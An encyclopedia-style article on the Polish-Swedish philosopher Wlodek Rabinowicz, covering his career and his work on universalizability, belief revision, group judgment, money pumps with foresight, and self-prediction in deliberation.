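# Wlodek Rabinowicz: his career and his work on choice and value

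## Career, offices and collaborators

Włodzimierz Rabinowicz, who publishes as Wlodek Rabinowicz, is a Polish-Swedish philosopher, born in Warsaw in 1947, and professor emeritus of practical philosophy at Lund University. "Practical philosophy" is the Swedish name for the half of philosophy that deals with action and value, especially ethics. Most of his work is in two parts of it: decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given what one wants and believes, and value theory, the study of what it means to call something good and how one good thing compares with another.

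Preference orderings and subjective probabilities come up throughout. A preference ordering ranks options by how much a person prefers them, with ties allowed. A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something. Several of Rabinowicz's best-known arguments concern cases where one of these concepts doesn't apply well, such as when someone's preferences run in a circle or when the probability in question is that of the person's own next choice.

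### From Warsaw to Lund

Rabinowicz began studying philosophy at Warsaw University in the autumn of 1964 but never finished the degree. On 8 March 1968, Women's Day, police beat students on the campus and dragged women by the hair. According to Brzostek's *1968* (2008), this violence was the direct reason the protests spread. The curriculum vitae in Lund University's *Wlodek Rabinowicz* states that Warsaw University expelled him after the student rebellion. By the autumn of 1969 he was studying philosophy and aesthetics at Uppsala.

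He took his first degree there in June 1970, started a doctorate that autumn, and taught in the department from 1971. He received his doctorate in September 1979. He was associate professor at Uppsala from 1980 to 1995, acting full professor from 1987 to 1989, and chair of the department from 1988 to 1993. In 1994–95 he was also one of the directors of the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS), an Uppsala institute that gives visiting scholars time for research, as SCAS's *Wlodek Rabinowicz* records.

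Rabinowicz held the chair of practical philosophy at Lund from February 1995 until he retired in 2014. He stayed on at Lund as a researcher and then as senior professor. He was also Centennial Professor at the LSE from 2013 to 2016 and an honorary visiting professor at York from 2016 to 2020. At the Australian National University, he was an adjunct professor from 2003 to 2007 and an honorary professor from 2017 to 2020.

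Rabinowicz was editor-in-chief of the Swedish journal *Theoria* from 1996 to 1999 and has remained one of its editors. He also helped edit *Economics and Philosophy* from 1997 to 2002 and *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* from 2013 to 2016. He was president of the European Society for Analytic Philosophy from 1999 to 2002 and chairman of the Swedish Philosophical Society from 2007 to 2009. In 2004 he joined the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' committee for the Rolf Schock Prize in Logic and Philosophy, which he chaired from 2009 to 2014. The prize went to Hilary Putnam in 2011 and Derek Parfit in 2014, according to Cliffipedia's *Rolf Schock Prizes*.

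The Institut International de Philosophie elected Rabinowicz in 2000, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in 2004, the Royal Swedish Academy of Letters, History and Antiquities in 2006 and Academia Europaea in 2009. The British Academy made him a corresponding fellow in 2022 (Lund University, *Wlodek Rabinowicz har invalts i British Academy*, 2022). His Lund University staff profile, *Wlodek Rabinowicz*, lists no later post or honour. Colleagues have written two volumes of papers in his honour: *Odds and Ends* (1996), for his fiftieth birthday, and *Hommage à Wlodek* (2007), which contains sixty papers.

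### The thesis on universalizability

His doctoral thesis, *Universalizability*, was published as a book in the same year, 1979. It is about the principle that, as Rabinowicz states it, the moral properties of things are essentially independent of their purely individual, or "numerical", aspects. For example, if Anna has borrowed money from Bertil and ought to pay it back, then in a situation exactly like this one except that they have changed places, Bertil ought to pay Anna.

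The principle demands less than the golden rule or Kant's categorical imperative, with which it is easily confused. Those prescribe how to act, but universalizability is conditional. As Anna Jedynak explains in her review, *Zasada uogólnialności w wersji Rabinowicza*, it means that if there is an obligation in one case, there is a similar obligation in every similar case. A moral code on which all debtors deserve a flogging would satisfy the principle.

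Rabinowicz wanted to know what exactly the principle claims, and what picture of the world it needs. He used possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might be. Write $wEv$ for "$w$ and $v$ are sufficiently similar in their non-individual respects". Write $wDu$ for "$u$ is a deontic alternative to $w$", which means, roughly, that everything that ought to be the case in $w$ is the case in $u$. The review of the book entitled *Universalizability* gives the principle in this form:

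$$\text{if } wEv \text{ and } wDu, \text{ then there is a } z \text{ such that } vDz \text{ and } uEz.$$

In the example, $w$ is the world where Anna owes the money, $v$ is the one where Bertil owes it, and $u$ is the one where Anna has paid. The formula requires a world $z$ that is morally acceptable from the standpoint of $v$ and resembles $u$. Here $z$ is the world where Bertil has paid.

The condition's content depends on how $E$ is read. If $E$ means exact similarity, a problem arises from Leibnizianism, the metaphysical view that things exactly alike in all their general features are one and the same thing. On that view, $wEv$ just means that $w$ and $v$ are the same world, so the condition is true whatever morality is like (let $z$ be $u$ itself) and places no constraint on it. If $E$ means similarity in the morally relevant respects, somebody has to specify those respects. In the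 chapter *The Universalizability Dilemma*, Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher John Hospers, who complained that until this is settled the rule "gives us no clear guidance".

His solution drops similarity and starts from the difference between general and individual propositions. He treats a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true. He lays down axioms for general propositions rather than defining them: there are both general and individual propositions, the complement of a general proposition is general, and so is the union of general propositions that do not overlap. It follows that the set of all situations is general, since it is the union of any general proposition and its complement. So "Socrates is a philosopher or Socrates is not a philosopher" counts as general, even though it names an individual, because it is true in every situation.

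The formal work mainly showed that the principle fits better with one metaphysics than with the other. If exactly similar but distinct situations are possible, the new condition is equivalent to one of the older ones stated in terms of similarity, and with some further assumptions both conditions follow from the metaphysics. Leibnizianism gives the new condition no such support. The version with relevant similarity can be proved only from strengthened forms of Leibnizianism, which are unacceptable on other grounds. A Leibnizian can consistently be a universalist about ethics, but the universalism then lacks a foundation.

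Jedynak's main objection is that the axioms don't settle which propositions are general and which are individual, since many different ways of dividing them would satisfy the axioms. The objection seems right, and it is most serious for Leibnizians, the case for which the new version was needed. An opponent of Leibniz can say that a proposition is general when it never distinguishes between two exactly similar situations. A Leibnizian who says this makes every proposition general, which the axioms forbid.

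### Belief revision with Sten Lindström

At Uppsala, Rabinowicz worked for years with the logician Sten Lindström on belief revision, the theory of how a person's beliefs should change when they conflict with new information. The standard theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, treats revision as a function that takes the old beliefs and the new information and returns exactly one new set of beliefs.

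Which beliefs survive revision depends on their "epistemic entrenchment", or how firmly the person holds them. Belief $A$ is at least as entrenched as $B$ if a person who had to give up "$A$ and $B$" ought to stop believing $B$. Gärdenfors assumed that any two beliefs can be ranked in this way. Lindström and Rabinowicz dropped this assumption in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision* (1991).

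For example, someone believes that Anna is in Lund and that Bertil is in Lund, and then learns that at most one of them is.

- If the belief about Anna is the firmer one, it stays, and the person concludes that Bertil is elsewhere.
- If the two beliefs are exactly equally firm, both must go. The axioms make the conjunction as firm as each of its parts, so no standard of firmness lets one belief through and keeps the other out.
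- If the two cannot be ranked, the conjunction is strictly less firm than either part. There are then two strongest positions to fall back on, one that keeps Anna in Lund and one that keeps Bertil there. Each gives a reasonable revision.

A tie and a failure of ranking look much the same but lead to different results. The logician Adam Grove had represented the fallback positions in the standard theory as spheres nested around the person's present beliefs, and there is always a smallest sphere consistent with the new information. Without full ranking, the spheres become ellipses that cut across each other, and several of them can be smallest, in the sense that none contains a smaller one consistent with the information. Revision is then a relation between belief sets rather than a function.

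Lindström and Rabinowicz also proved that any incomplete ranking can be represented by a family of complete ones, with $A$ at least as entrenched as $B$ exactly when every ranking in the family puts $A$ at least as high as $B$. They compared this to describing someone's state of mind by a set of probability assignments instead of one. Rabinowicz later used a similar construction for comparisons of value. In 1991, their axioms for relational revision still admitted some systems that no entrenchment ordering generates.

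In a second paper, *Belief revision, epistemic conditionals and the Ramsey test*, Lindström and Rabinowicz (1992) applied the new approach to conditionals. The Ramsey test, named after Frank Ramsey, holds that "if A, then B" is acceptable to someone exactly when they should accept B upon revising their beliefs with A. Gärdenfors had shown that this clashes with a condition called Preservation, which says that learning something consistent with one's beliefs never requires giving any of them up. Lindström and Rabinowicz worked out what happens if one keeps the test and weakens Preservation, and what happens if one keeps Preservation and weakens the test.

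Hans Rott, a specialist in the field, wrote in a birthday volume that the pair "pioneered" relational belief change, and named Krister Segerberg, John Cantwell and Alexander Bochman among those who developed it further. Praise is expected in such a volume, but the list of followers is a matter of record. In *Bounded Revision* (2007), Rott also noted that the theory allows several revisions without specifying what would single one out. His own model adds a second sentence to the input, which determines how firmly the person is to accept the new information.

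### Group decisions with Luc Bovens

Rabinowicz and the philosopher Luc Bovens studied a puzzle about committees that legal theorists had noticed in jury votes. In their example, a candidate deserves tenure, a permanent academic post, only if good enough at both teaching and research. Three colleagues judge the candidate as follows.

| | Good enough at teaching? | Good enough at research? | Tenure? |
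|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second voter | Yes | No | No |
| Third voter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly, the outcome depends on which votes the dean counts. The candidate gets tenure if the dean counts votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but loses two to one if the dean counts votes on tenure itself.

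Which procedure should the dean use? Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, take it that there is a fact about whether the candidate deserves tenure, and ask which procedure is likelier to find it. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem. Let each of $n$ voters, an odd number, be right about a question with probability $p$ above one half, independently of the others. Then the majority is right with probability

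$$P(M)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k},$$

which is greater than $p$ for any group of three or more and approaches 1 as the group grows.

Suppose first that the committee should be right for the right reasons, without a mistake on either premise. Voting on the premises achieves this with probability $P(M)^2$, where $P(M)$ is the probability that a majority is right about a given premise. Voting on the conclusion achieves it only if a majority of voters are each right about both premises. Each voter is right about both with probability $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of being right about one. For three voters who are right 60% of the time, premise voting succeeds 42% of the time and conclusion voting 30%. If $p$ is between 0.5 and about 0.71, $p^2$ is below one half, so as the group grows, conclusion voting becomes almost certain to fail this test and premise voting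 almost certain to pass it.

If only the verdict matters, conclusion voting can do better, because it benefits more from lucky errors. If a candidate is a fine researcher who cannot teach, a voter who thinks the candidate is a fine teacher and a poor researcher will still correctly vote against tenure. There is more room for such errors when the committee is small, its members are not very competent, and few candidates meet the standards. With three voters, $p$ at 0.6 and an even chance that the candidate meets each standard, conclusion voting reaches the right verdict about 73% of the time and premise voting 71%. If $p$ rises to 0.8, premise voting is ahead, 90% to 89%. These margins are small and depend on assumptions that a real department would not fully meet, such as voters being equally competent and judging independently, though Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the jury theorem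 itself still holds when both are relaxed somewhat.

The choice therefore depends partly on what we want from a committee. Philip Pettit had favoured voting on the premises because it makes a group's reasons public, so that citizens can contest them. Someone with that aim would place little value on a correct verdict reached through two mistakes. Rabinowicz had earlier written an appendix with Pettit on the same problem, and his calculations with Bovens confirmed only some of the guesses in it.

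### Other collaborators

Much of his other work is also joint. He and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, a colleague at Lund, wrote on things valued for their own sake and on the idea that to be valuable is to merit a favourable attitude. He worked with Gustaf Arrhenius, who took his doctorate at Uppsala in 2000, on goods that outrank any amount of some lesser good and on whether existence can be better for a person than never existing. He and Jan Österberg distinguished two readings of preference utilitarianism. Österberg also took his doctorate at Uppsala, in 1986, according to the university's list *Avhandlingar i filosofi 1940–2000*. Rabinowicz wrote a paper with Alan Hájek on degrees of commensurability and two with Lina Eriksson on whether betting odds can measure belief. He also worked with Magnus Jiborn on reasoning backwards through repeated games, and published a new money pump with Johan Gustafsson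 in 2020.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that people cannot assign probabilities to the options they are still choosing between, and Rabinowicz answered that argument in 2002. Rabinowicz's curriculum vitae, which runs to July 2021, lists 172 numbered publications, and none is a joint paper with Spohn.

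## Money pumps and choices made in sequence

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone, by their own preferences, to pay for what they could have kept for free. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first one in 1955, crediting the idea to Norman Dalkey. Money pumps are usually meant to show that cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are irrational. Rabinowicz devised pumps that work even on people who know every offer in advance. He also argued that falling for a money pump does not prove that someone is irrational.

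Cyclic preferences can have ordinary causes. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz borrows an example from the philosopher George Schumm. Anna is choosing between three boxes of Christmas-tree ornaments, A, B and C, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She can see that A has a nicer red ball than B, that B has a nicer blue one than C, and that C has a nicer green one than A. In each of these comparisons, the other two colours look the same to her because she can't tell very similar shades apart. So she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Rabinowicz also describes a circle of a hundred options, judged in a hundred respects, in which each option is better than the one before it in ninety-nine of those respects.

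Suppose Anna owns box A and would still prefer it to B if she had to pay a dollar for it. Write $A^-$ for having A but being a dollar poorer, and $X \succ Y$ for "Anna prefers X to Y". Then

$$A^- \succ B \succ C \succ A \succ A^-.$$

She also prefers C to $A^-$, as one would expect, since she prefers C to A even when A is free.

### The standard pump

Anna has A, and a trader offers her C for it. If she accepts, he offers her B for C, and if she accepts that too, he offers her A in exchange for B and a dollar. Each time she prefers what he offers to what she has. If she simply follows her preferences, she makes all three trades and ends up with $A^-$.

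The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that Anna would see this coming. The pump counts against her preferences only if she knows the whole series in advance, because a trader who knows more than his customer can exploit even perfectly rational people.

If she does, she can use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and then working back to the present one. At the third offer she would take $A^-$ rather than keep B. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to $A^-$, while refusing it would leave her with C, which she prefers, so she would refuse. That makes the first offer a choice between C and A. She accepts it, pays nothing and keeps C.

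Rabinowicz (1995) took this view himself in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*. The reasoning holds for pumps of this kind with any number of options. Anna can always keep A by refusing the first offer, and she correctly foresees where accepting it would lead, so she accepts only if she prefers that result to A.

### A trader who repeats his offers

In the autumn of 1997, while thinking about a draft by the philosopher Howard Sobel, Rabinowicz noticed that this defence depends on a refusal ending the series. He made the trader persistent, so that if Anna refuses an offer, the trader makes it again at the next stage. There are exactly three offers. In the version below, she pays only when she trades B for A, whereas in Rabinowicz's original version she pays a little for every trade.

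| Stage | Anna has | If she accepts, she ends up with | If she refuses, she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third offer | B | $A^-$ | B |
| Third offer | C | B | C |
| Third offer | A | C | A |
| Second offer | C | $A^-$ | B |
| Second offer | A | B | C |
| First offer | A | $A^-$ | B |

The rows for the second offer use the predictions for the third, and the row for the first offer uses those for the second. In every row, Anna prefers the result of accepting. So she makes all three trades, even though she foresees that she will end up paying a dollar for the box she started with.

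More offers would not help her. If she knows that she will accept every later offer, accepting the present one takes her one step further round the circle than refusing it would, and she always prefers to be one step further on. The argument requires only that the small payments never add up to enough to reverse a preference.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

The main objection to this pump concerns backward induction. According to the table, a rational Anna accepts the first offer. To work out what would happen if she refused it, she has to imagine herself still holding A when the second offer comes, which could happen only if she had acted irrationally. Having done so once, she might do so again, so it is unclear why she or anyone else should then expect her to choose rationally at the third offer.

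Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how seriously this weakens the backward-induction argument. Suppose Anna expects that if she refuses the first offer, she will act rationally and end up with B. But she expects that if she accepted it, she would foolishly refuse every later offer and be left with C. She prefers B to C, so accepting the first offer is irrational, and all the foolish choices she predicts would come after that irrational one. Her expectations are consistent, and she keeps her dollar. Backward induction rules this out only by assuming that she expects to choose rationally later even if she has already chosen irrationally.

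Rabinowicz knew of the objection in 2000 and thought a short pump could survive it. He wrote that Anna would have evidence of having acted irrationally only at the last choice, where what she should do doesn't depend on any prediction. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Tom Dougherty pointed out that this is a slip, since Anna can face the second offer after wrongly refusing the first. Rabinowicz's claim is true of the standard pump, which he was discussing, but a footnote extends his remarks to the new one. Rabinowicz also replied that a person who starts out confident can dismiss one lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty answered that some people are not so confident, and that two isolated mistakes in a row would be a big coincidence.

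### Problems in which the right move ends the series

Rabinowicz had already found, in 1998, a class of problems in which backward induction requires much less trust in one's future rationality. He called a problem BI-terminating if, at every point, the move that backward induction prescribes ends the series. In such problems, we need only assume that Anna stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at points she can reach by rational moves, whatever she would do after an irrational one.

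The pump with repeated offers is not BI-terminating, but *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a problem that is. The trader offers Anna B for A, then C for B, then A and an extra dollar for C, and the series ends if she refuses an offer. Suppose she prefers C to A with an extra dollar. She would then refuse the last offer and keep C. She would therefore refuse the second offer, because she prefers B to C, and so she refuses the first, because she prefers A to B. If she had accepted all three offers, she would have had A and an extra dollar.

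Anna does badly here by her own standards, but nobody makes money out of her. Rabinowicz claimed in 2001 that a scheme for exploiting her could not be BI-terminating, and he said much the same in *Safeguards of a disunified mind* (2014). In 2020, he and Johan Gustafsson showed that this was wrong.

### The pump of 2020

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, turned the 2001 problem round. They replaced the bonus at the end with a charge at the start, and made acceptance rather than refusal end the series. Anna holds A, and the trader makes up to three offers:

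- She can pay him a dollar to keep A and hear no more offers.
- If she refuses to pay, she can swap A for B.
- If she refuses that as well, she can swap A for C.

She would accept C at the end, because she prefers it to A. Knowing this, she would take B when the trader offered it, because she prefers B to C. Knowing that, she pays the dollar, because she prefers $A^-$ to B. She has paid to keep a box she would still have if she had refused all three offers.

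Backward induction prescribes accepting at each choice, and accepting ends the series, so the problem is BI-terminating. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz could therefore prove the same conclusion by contradiction, using only the weaker assumption about trust.

1. Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. Then Anna can reach the offer of B by a rational move, so she is still rational there, and trusts herself to be rational at any later point that rational moves lead to.
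2. Suppose that refusing B is rational too. Then the offer of C is such a point, and she knows that she would accept it. Refusing B therefore gets her C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B is not rational.
3. Since she is rational when the trader offers B, she accepts it. Refusing to pay therefore gets her B. But she prefers $A^-$ to B, so refusing to pay is not rational, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

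Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that no contradiction follows from supposing that Anna pays rationally, since she may well expect to end up with B if she doesn't pay. This is their reply to the suspicion that paying is also irrational, which would leave her with no rational move.

A similar proof fails for the pump with repeated offers because it requires showing that accepting the first offer leads to $A^-$, and nobody can show this without first assuming that accepting the offer is rational.

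The new pump can also take far more than a dollar. Suppose that Anna's preferences hold at any price, as long as the option she prefers costs only one cent more than the next. The trader first offers to let her keep A for a million dollars and two cents. If she refuses, he offers her B for a cent less, then C for a cent less again, and so on round the circle until the price is down to one cent. She accepts the first offer. The series has about a hundred million offers, so the result concerns the structure of her preferences rather than a practical risk.

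### Pumps without backward induction

Dougherty's own pump avoids backward induction. Anna starts with one box of each kind. The trader offers her a C for an A, then a B for a C, then an A for a B and a dollar. In each trade she prefers what she gets to what she gives up, whatever she does about the other two, so she has reason to accept it without predicting anything. After three trades she again has one box of each kind, but a dollar less.

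Dougherty admits that the argument has two limits. First, the goods must come in units, and Anna's preferences between them must not depend on how many she already has. Someone whose preferences are cyclic over single boxes but not over larger collections escapes the pump. Second, Anna's choices must not influence one another. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it. To rule this out, Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that her choices don't change her preferences and that she always chooses solely on the basis of her preferences.

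Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that it isn't enough, because a bad choice now might damage her rationality later, and she might then turn down a trade precisely because she prefers to accept it. This behaviour is strange, but Dougherty's conditions allow it. The first limit seems more serious, since many things people have preferences about, such as careers, do not come in interchangeable units. Dougherty offered the argument as a complement to Rabinowicz's, and the 2020 pump has removed much of the need for it.

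John Cantwell had proposed another pump of this type. Whatever Anna does at the start, she ends up paying for something she could have had for free. But that may not be the thing she began with. She may even end up better off, and it is not clear that any trader would profit.

### Is Anna irrational?

Rabinowicz argued in 2000 that whether a trader can exploit Anna doesn't settle whether she is irrational. We judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its effects, and Anna has grounds for each of her preferences because she has looked at the ornaments.

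He compared her to someone who has good reason to distrust their own future beliefs. Bas van Fraassen had proposed a principle called Reflection, on which a person's present probabilities should defer to their later ones:

$$P(H \mid P'(H)=k)=k,$$

where $P$ is the person's probability now and $P'$ their probability at some later time. Now suppose Bertil fears that someone will brainwash him into being too sceptical about $H$. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he will come to give $H$ a probability of 1/2, and his present probability for $H$, given that this happens, is 3/4. This violates Reflection, and it looks entirely sensible.

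Yet a bookmaker can make Bertil lose for certain. Today the bookmaker sells him two bets. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if Bertil's probability for $H$ becomes 1/2. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if $H$ is true, with a full refund if his probability does not become 1/2. If it does, the bookmaker later gives Bertil 10 in return for a promise to pay 20 if $H$ is true, in effect buying back the second bet for less than Bertil paid. Each deal is fair by Bertil's probabilities at the time, but he loses 1 in either case. If his probability does not become 1/2, he loses the price of the first bet. If it does, he gains 4 on that bet and loses 5 on the other two deals.

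Refusing today's bets doesn't help Bertil if a persistent bookmaker will offer the later deal anyway and adds a small reward to every deal. Bertil knows that he will accept the later deal whatever he does now, so today's bets can only improve his prospects. He therefore has reason to take each bet even though he foresees a sure loss.

There is an obvious difference between the two cases, which Magnus Jiborn and Edward McClennen pressed on Rabinowicz. Bertil expects his judgement to get worse, whereas Anna expects to stay just as she is. McClennen's own remedy for people like Anna was resolute choice, which means adopting a plan at the start and keeping to it, even at steps where one would have preferred to do something else had one not adopted it. As he described it in his 1990 book, adopting the plan changes what the person later prefers, so that when such a step comes they want to take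 it. If Anna resolves to refuse every offer and does so, she keeps both A and her dollar. (She does need to be able to pick a best plan in the first place. Some people with cyclic preferences can choose from all the options together, but for others no option is worth choosing when they see the whole set.)

Rabinowicz denied that Anna is irrational for failing to be resolute, even if resolute choice would save her. He thought resoluteness was a useful ability, which people have in different degrees and can train, but not a requirement of rationality. The rationality of Anna's decision depends on what she believes and values when she makes it. Whether she can control her later choices is one of the facts she has to take into account.

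He added an analogy with a married couple who own things jointly. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. She swaps A for C, he swaps C for B, and she pays a dollar to swap B for A. The couple have lost a dollar, though neither has cyclic preferences or did anything irrational. Rabinowicz thinks a person at different times is not so different from a couple. Accepting several bets offered at the same moment that together guarantee a loss would be a sign of real irrationality, but anyone with a little logical insight can add up the bets and refuse them all.

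Gustafsson's book defends the inference that Rabinowicz rejected. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free. He also holds that if preferences would force a person into irrationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, since whether someone is rational should not depend on luck. He grants that Anna's payment seems rational given her preferences. But he argues that she can't rely on keeping A only because her preferences are cyclic, so those preferences are at fault.

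He also argues against all six forms of resolute choice that he finds in the literature. If Anna keeps to her plan when she prefers to depart from it, she is irrational at that moment, because her preferences already cover everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the money pump only by giving up her cyclic preferences, and then "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she has an option that the original problem did not contain. And if she values sticking to a plan for its own sake, she is treating a past decision as a reason even though the grounds for that decision have gone.

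Rabinowicz could accept much of this, since he never said that Anna had to be resolute. The brainwashing case is awkward for Gustafsson, because Bertil also knowingly accepts a loss he could avoid by refusing everything. But Gustafsson's pumps concern people whose preferences stay fixed, so he can treat Bertil's case as different. The analogy with the couple doesn't obviously remove that difference, because each spouse has coherent preferences, while Anna has the whole circle of preferences at every moment. Her best defence is probably that she has good grounds for each preference in the circle. The joint paper of 2020 leaves the matter open and says that a proper discussion would require another paper.

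### Wise choice and the exchange with Seidenfeld

Rabinowicz's own account of sequential choice, which he called wise choice, lies between backward induction and resolute choice. Backward induction, as usually understood, assumes that Anna's later preferences do not depend on what she has planned. Resolute choice treats choosing a plan as a single decision that a robot could then carry out. Rabinowicz rejected both assumptions in 1995. A wise chooser works out which plans she would actually carry out if she adopted them, and then picks the best of those. Anna can keep A for free if she knows she would stick to refusing every offer. If she knows she wouldn't, that plan is not available to her, and she may rationally pay the dollar. This involves predicting her later choices, which is less contentious than predicting the choice she is now making.

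He developed the idea for people who violate the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the rest of the lottery is the same. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a 10/11 chance of five million, but prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. These preferences violate the axiom, because a 10% chance of five million is the same as an 11% chance of getting a 10/11 chance of five million.

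The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld argued that backward induction cannot make such people coherent. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, uses a choice between two routes to illustrate the problem. Each route gives an 11% chance of getting to choose a prize, and otherwise no prize. The free route offers a choice between a million dollars and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million. The other route costs a small fee, and the only prize worth choosing there is the gamble. Someone with the preferences just described expects to take the million on the free route. They therefore compare an 11% chance of one million with a 10% chance of five million, and pay the fee. But if the gamble on the paid route is replaced with a sum of money that they find exactly as good, they switch to the free route, because that sum is less than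 a million.

Seidenfeld thought this was incoherent, since replacing one option with an equally good one should not affect which plans are acceptable. McClennen objected that this requirement is too close to Independence to be used in an argument for it. Seidenfeld then offered a proof of the requirement from backward induction and a single fixed ordering of plans. Rabinowicz replied that the proof depends on what a person should predict about a later choice between equally good moves. If they assume that they will follow their plan, or that they are equally likely to make either move, the proof is invalid. On a looser account of which plans a person can carry out, the proof needs a premise that someone who violates Independence has no reason to accept.

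*Theory and Decision* published three more papers in this exchange in a single issue. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, replied that the proof was meant only for people with stable preferences, and that someone who violates Independence in this way cannot remain indifferent between the two options throughout. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, tried to answer the objection by clarifying what it means for preferences to be stable. Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, responded with a sequential decision in which two options are both acceptable even though the person strictly prefers one of them.

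## Can a person who is deciding predict the decision?

To foresee a money pump, Anna has to predict what she will choose later. Most philosophers think she can do that, but many deny that she can predict the choice she is making now. The American philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz separated two versions of the claim.

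- The weak thesis: a person who is choosing does not give any of the options a probability of one or zero.
- The strong thesis: a person who is choosing gives the options no probability at all.

Suppose Anna is deciding between red and white wine. Under the weak thesis, she can think it 70% likely that she will choose the red, but she can't be certain of it. Under the strong thesis, she can't assign any probability to choosing it. Rabinowicz argued only against the strong thesis, whose main defenders were Levi and Wolfgang Spohn.

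As Levi understood it, the strong thesis covers only the present choice. Anna may well have a probability for drinking red wine next Tuesday, but she loses it when she starts deciding on Tuesday evening. If the thesis also covered future choices, backward induction would often be impossible. Spohn at first considered extending the thesis to future actions, but by 1999 he had decided against it.

The thesis does extend to anything that depends on the present choice. Let $E$ be an event that Anna thinks more likely if she does $A$ than if she doesn't. If she had a probability for $E$, she could calculate one for $A$:

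$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not-}A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid \text{not-}A)}.$$

For example, she thinks a guest will be pleased with probability 0.9 if she picks the red and 0.4 if she picks the white. If she also gave "the guest will be pleased" an overall probability of 0.6, she would be committed to a probability of 0.4 that she will pick the red.

### What depends on it

Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, evaluates an action by how probable each outcome is given that one performs it. This conditional probability is usually defined as $P(O\mid A)=P(O\text{ and }A)/P(A)$, which is undefined if $A$ has no probability. Rabinowicz replied that a person can have the conditional probability without having $P(O\text{ and }A)$ or $P(A)$. Anna may be 90% sure that red wine would give her a headache without having any view on how likely she is to drink it. Spohn had suggested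 this reply himself. It weakens Jeffrey's original theory, which gives every proposition a probability.

Game theorists often assume that all players know that all of them are rational. A player who knows this about herself, and can work out which moves are rational, knows that she won't make an irrational one. Even the weak thesis rules out such knowledge. Rabinowicz thought it would usually be enough for each player to believe that everyone else is rational, that everyone believes this of everyone else, and so on. To choose a move, a player needs to predict what the others will do, but she doesn't need to be sure that her own move will be rational.

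He was less confident about Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, a solution in which players base their moves on signals they observe. Aumann assumed that the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of moves, including their own. Rabinowicz did not know whether the result required this assumption.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, published in that year's birthday volume, answered that far more is at stake. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a person takes one box or two after a reliable predictor has guessed the choice and filled the boxes accordingly. Evidential and causal decision theory are supposed to disagree about what to do. Levi argued that this disagreement requires a probability for each prediction as well as the predictor's reliability, and that together these fix a probability for each choice. If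 the strong thesis is true, Newcomb's problem is therefore not a proper decision problem. Levi agreed with Rabinowicz that some versions of expected utility theory survive the thesis, but he thought the thesis important because other versions, such as Jeffrey's, do not.

### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi both connected belief with betting. Suppose Anna would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if it rains. The bet is then fair by her lights. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this view that is also her probability for rain. The rate has to be the same for all fair bets on rain, whatever their size. (To keep things simple, Rabinowicz counts prices and prizes directly in units of utility.)

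Spohn argued that a person has no betting rate for an action she is choosing. Suppose Anna is choosing between an evening at the cinema, worth 10 to her, and a concert, worth 15. Someone offers her a bet that she will go to the cinema.

- If the bet costs 9 and pays 12, she would gain 3 by winning it. That makes the cinema worth 13, still less than the concert, so she refuses the bet.
- If the bet costs 90 and pays 100, she would gain 10. That makes the cinema worth 20, so she takes the bet and goes to the cinema.

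She has refused to pay 75% of the prize but agreed to pay 90%. This makes sense because she is betting on her own action, so all that matters is whether the gain is large enough to change what she does. It would be absurd in a bet on rain. She therefore has no betting rate for A and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for A either.

Rabinowicz replied that the argument assumes Anna is certain to go to the cinema if she takes the bet. If she has doubts, she should worry about losing 90. She could be certain of going if she were certain of her own rationality, but then she would also be certain of her choice. The weak thesis rules that out, so Spohn can't have meant to rely on it.

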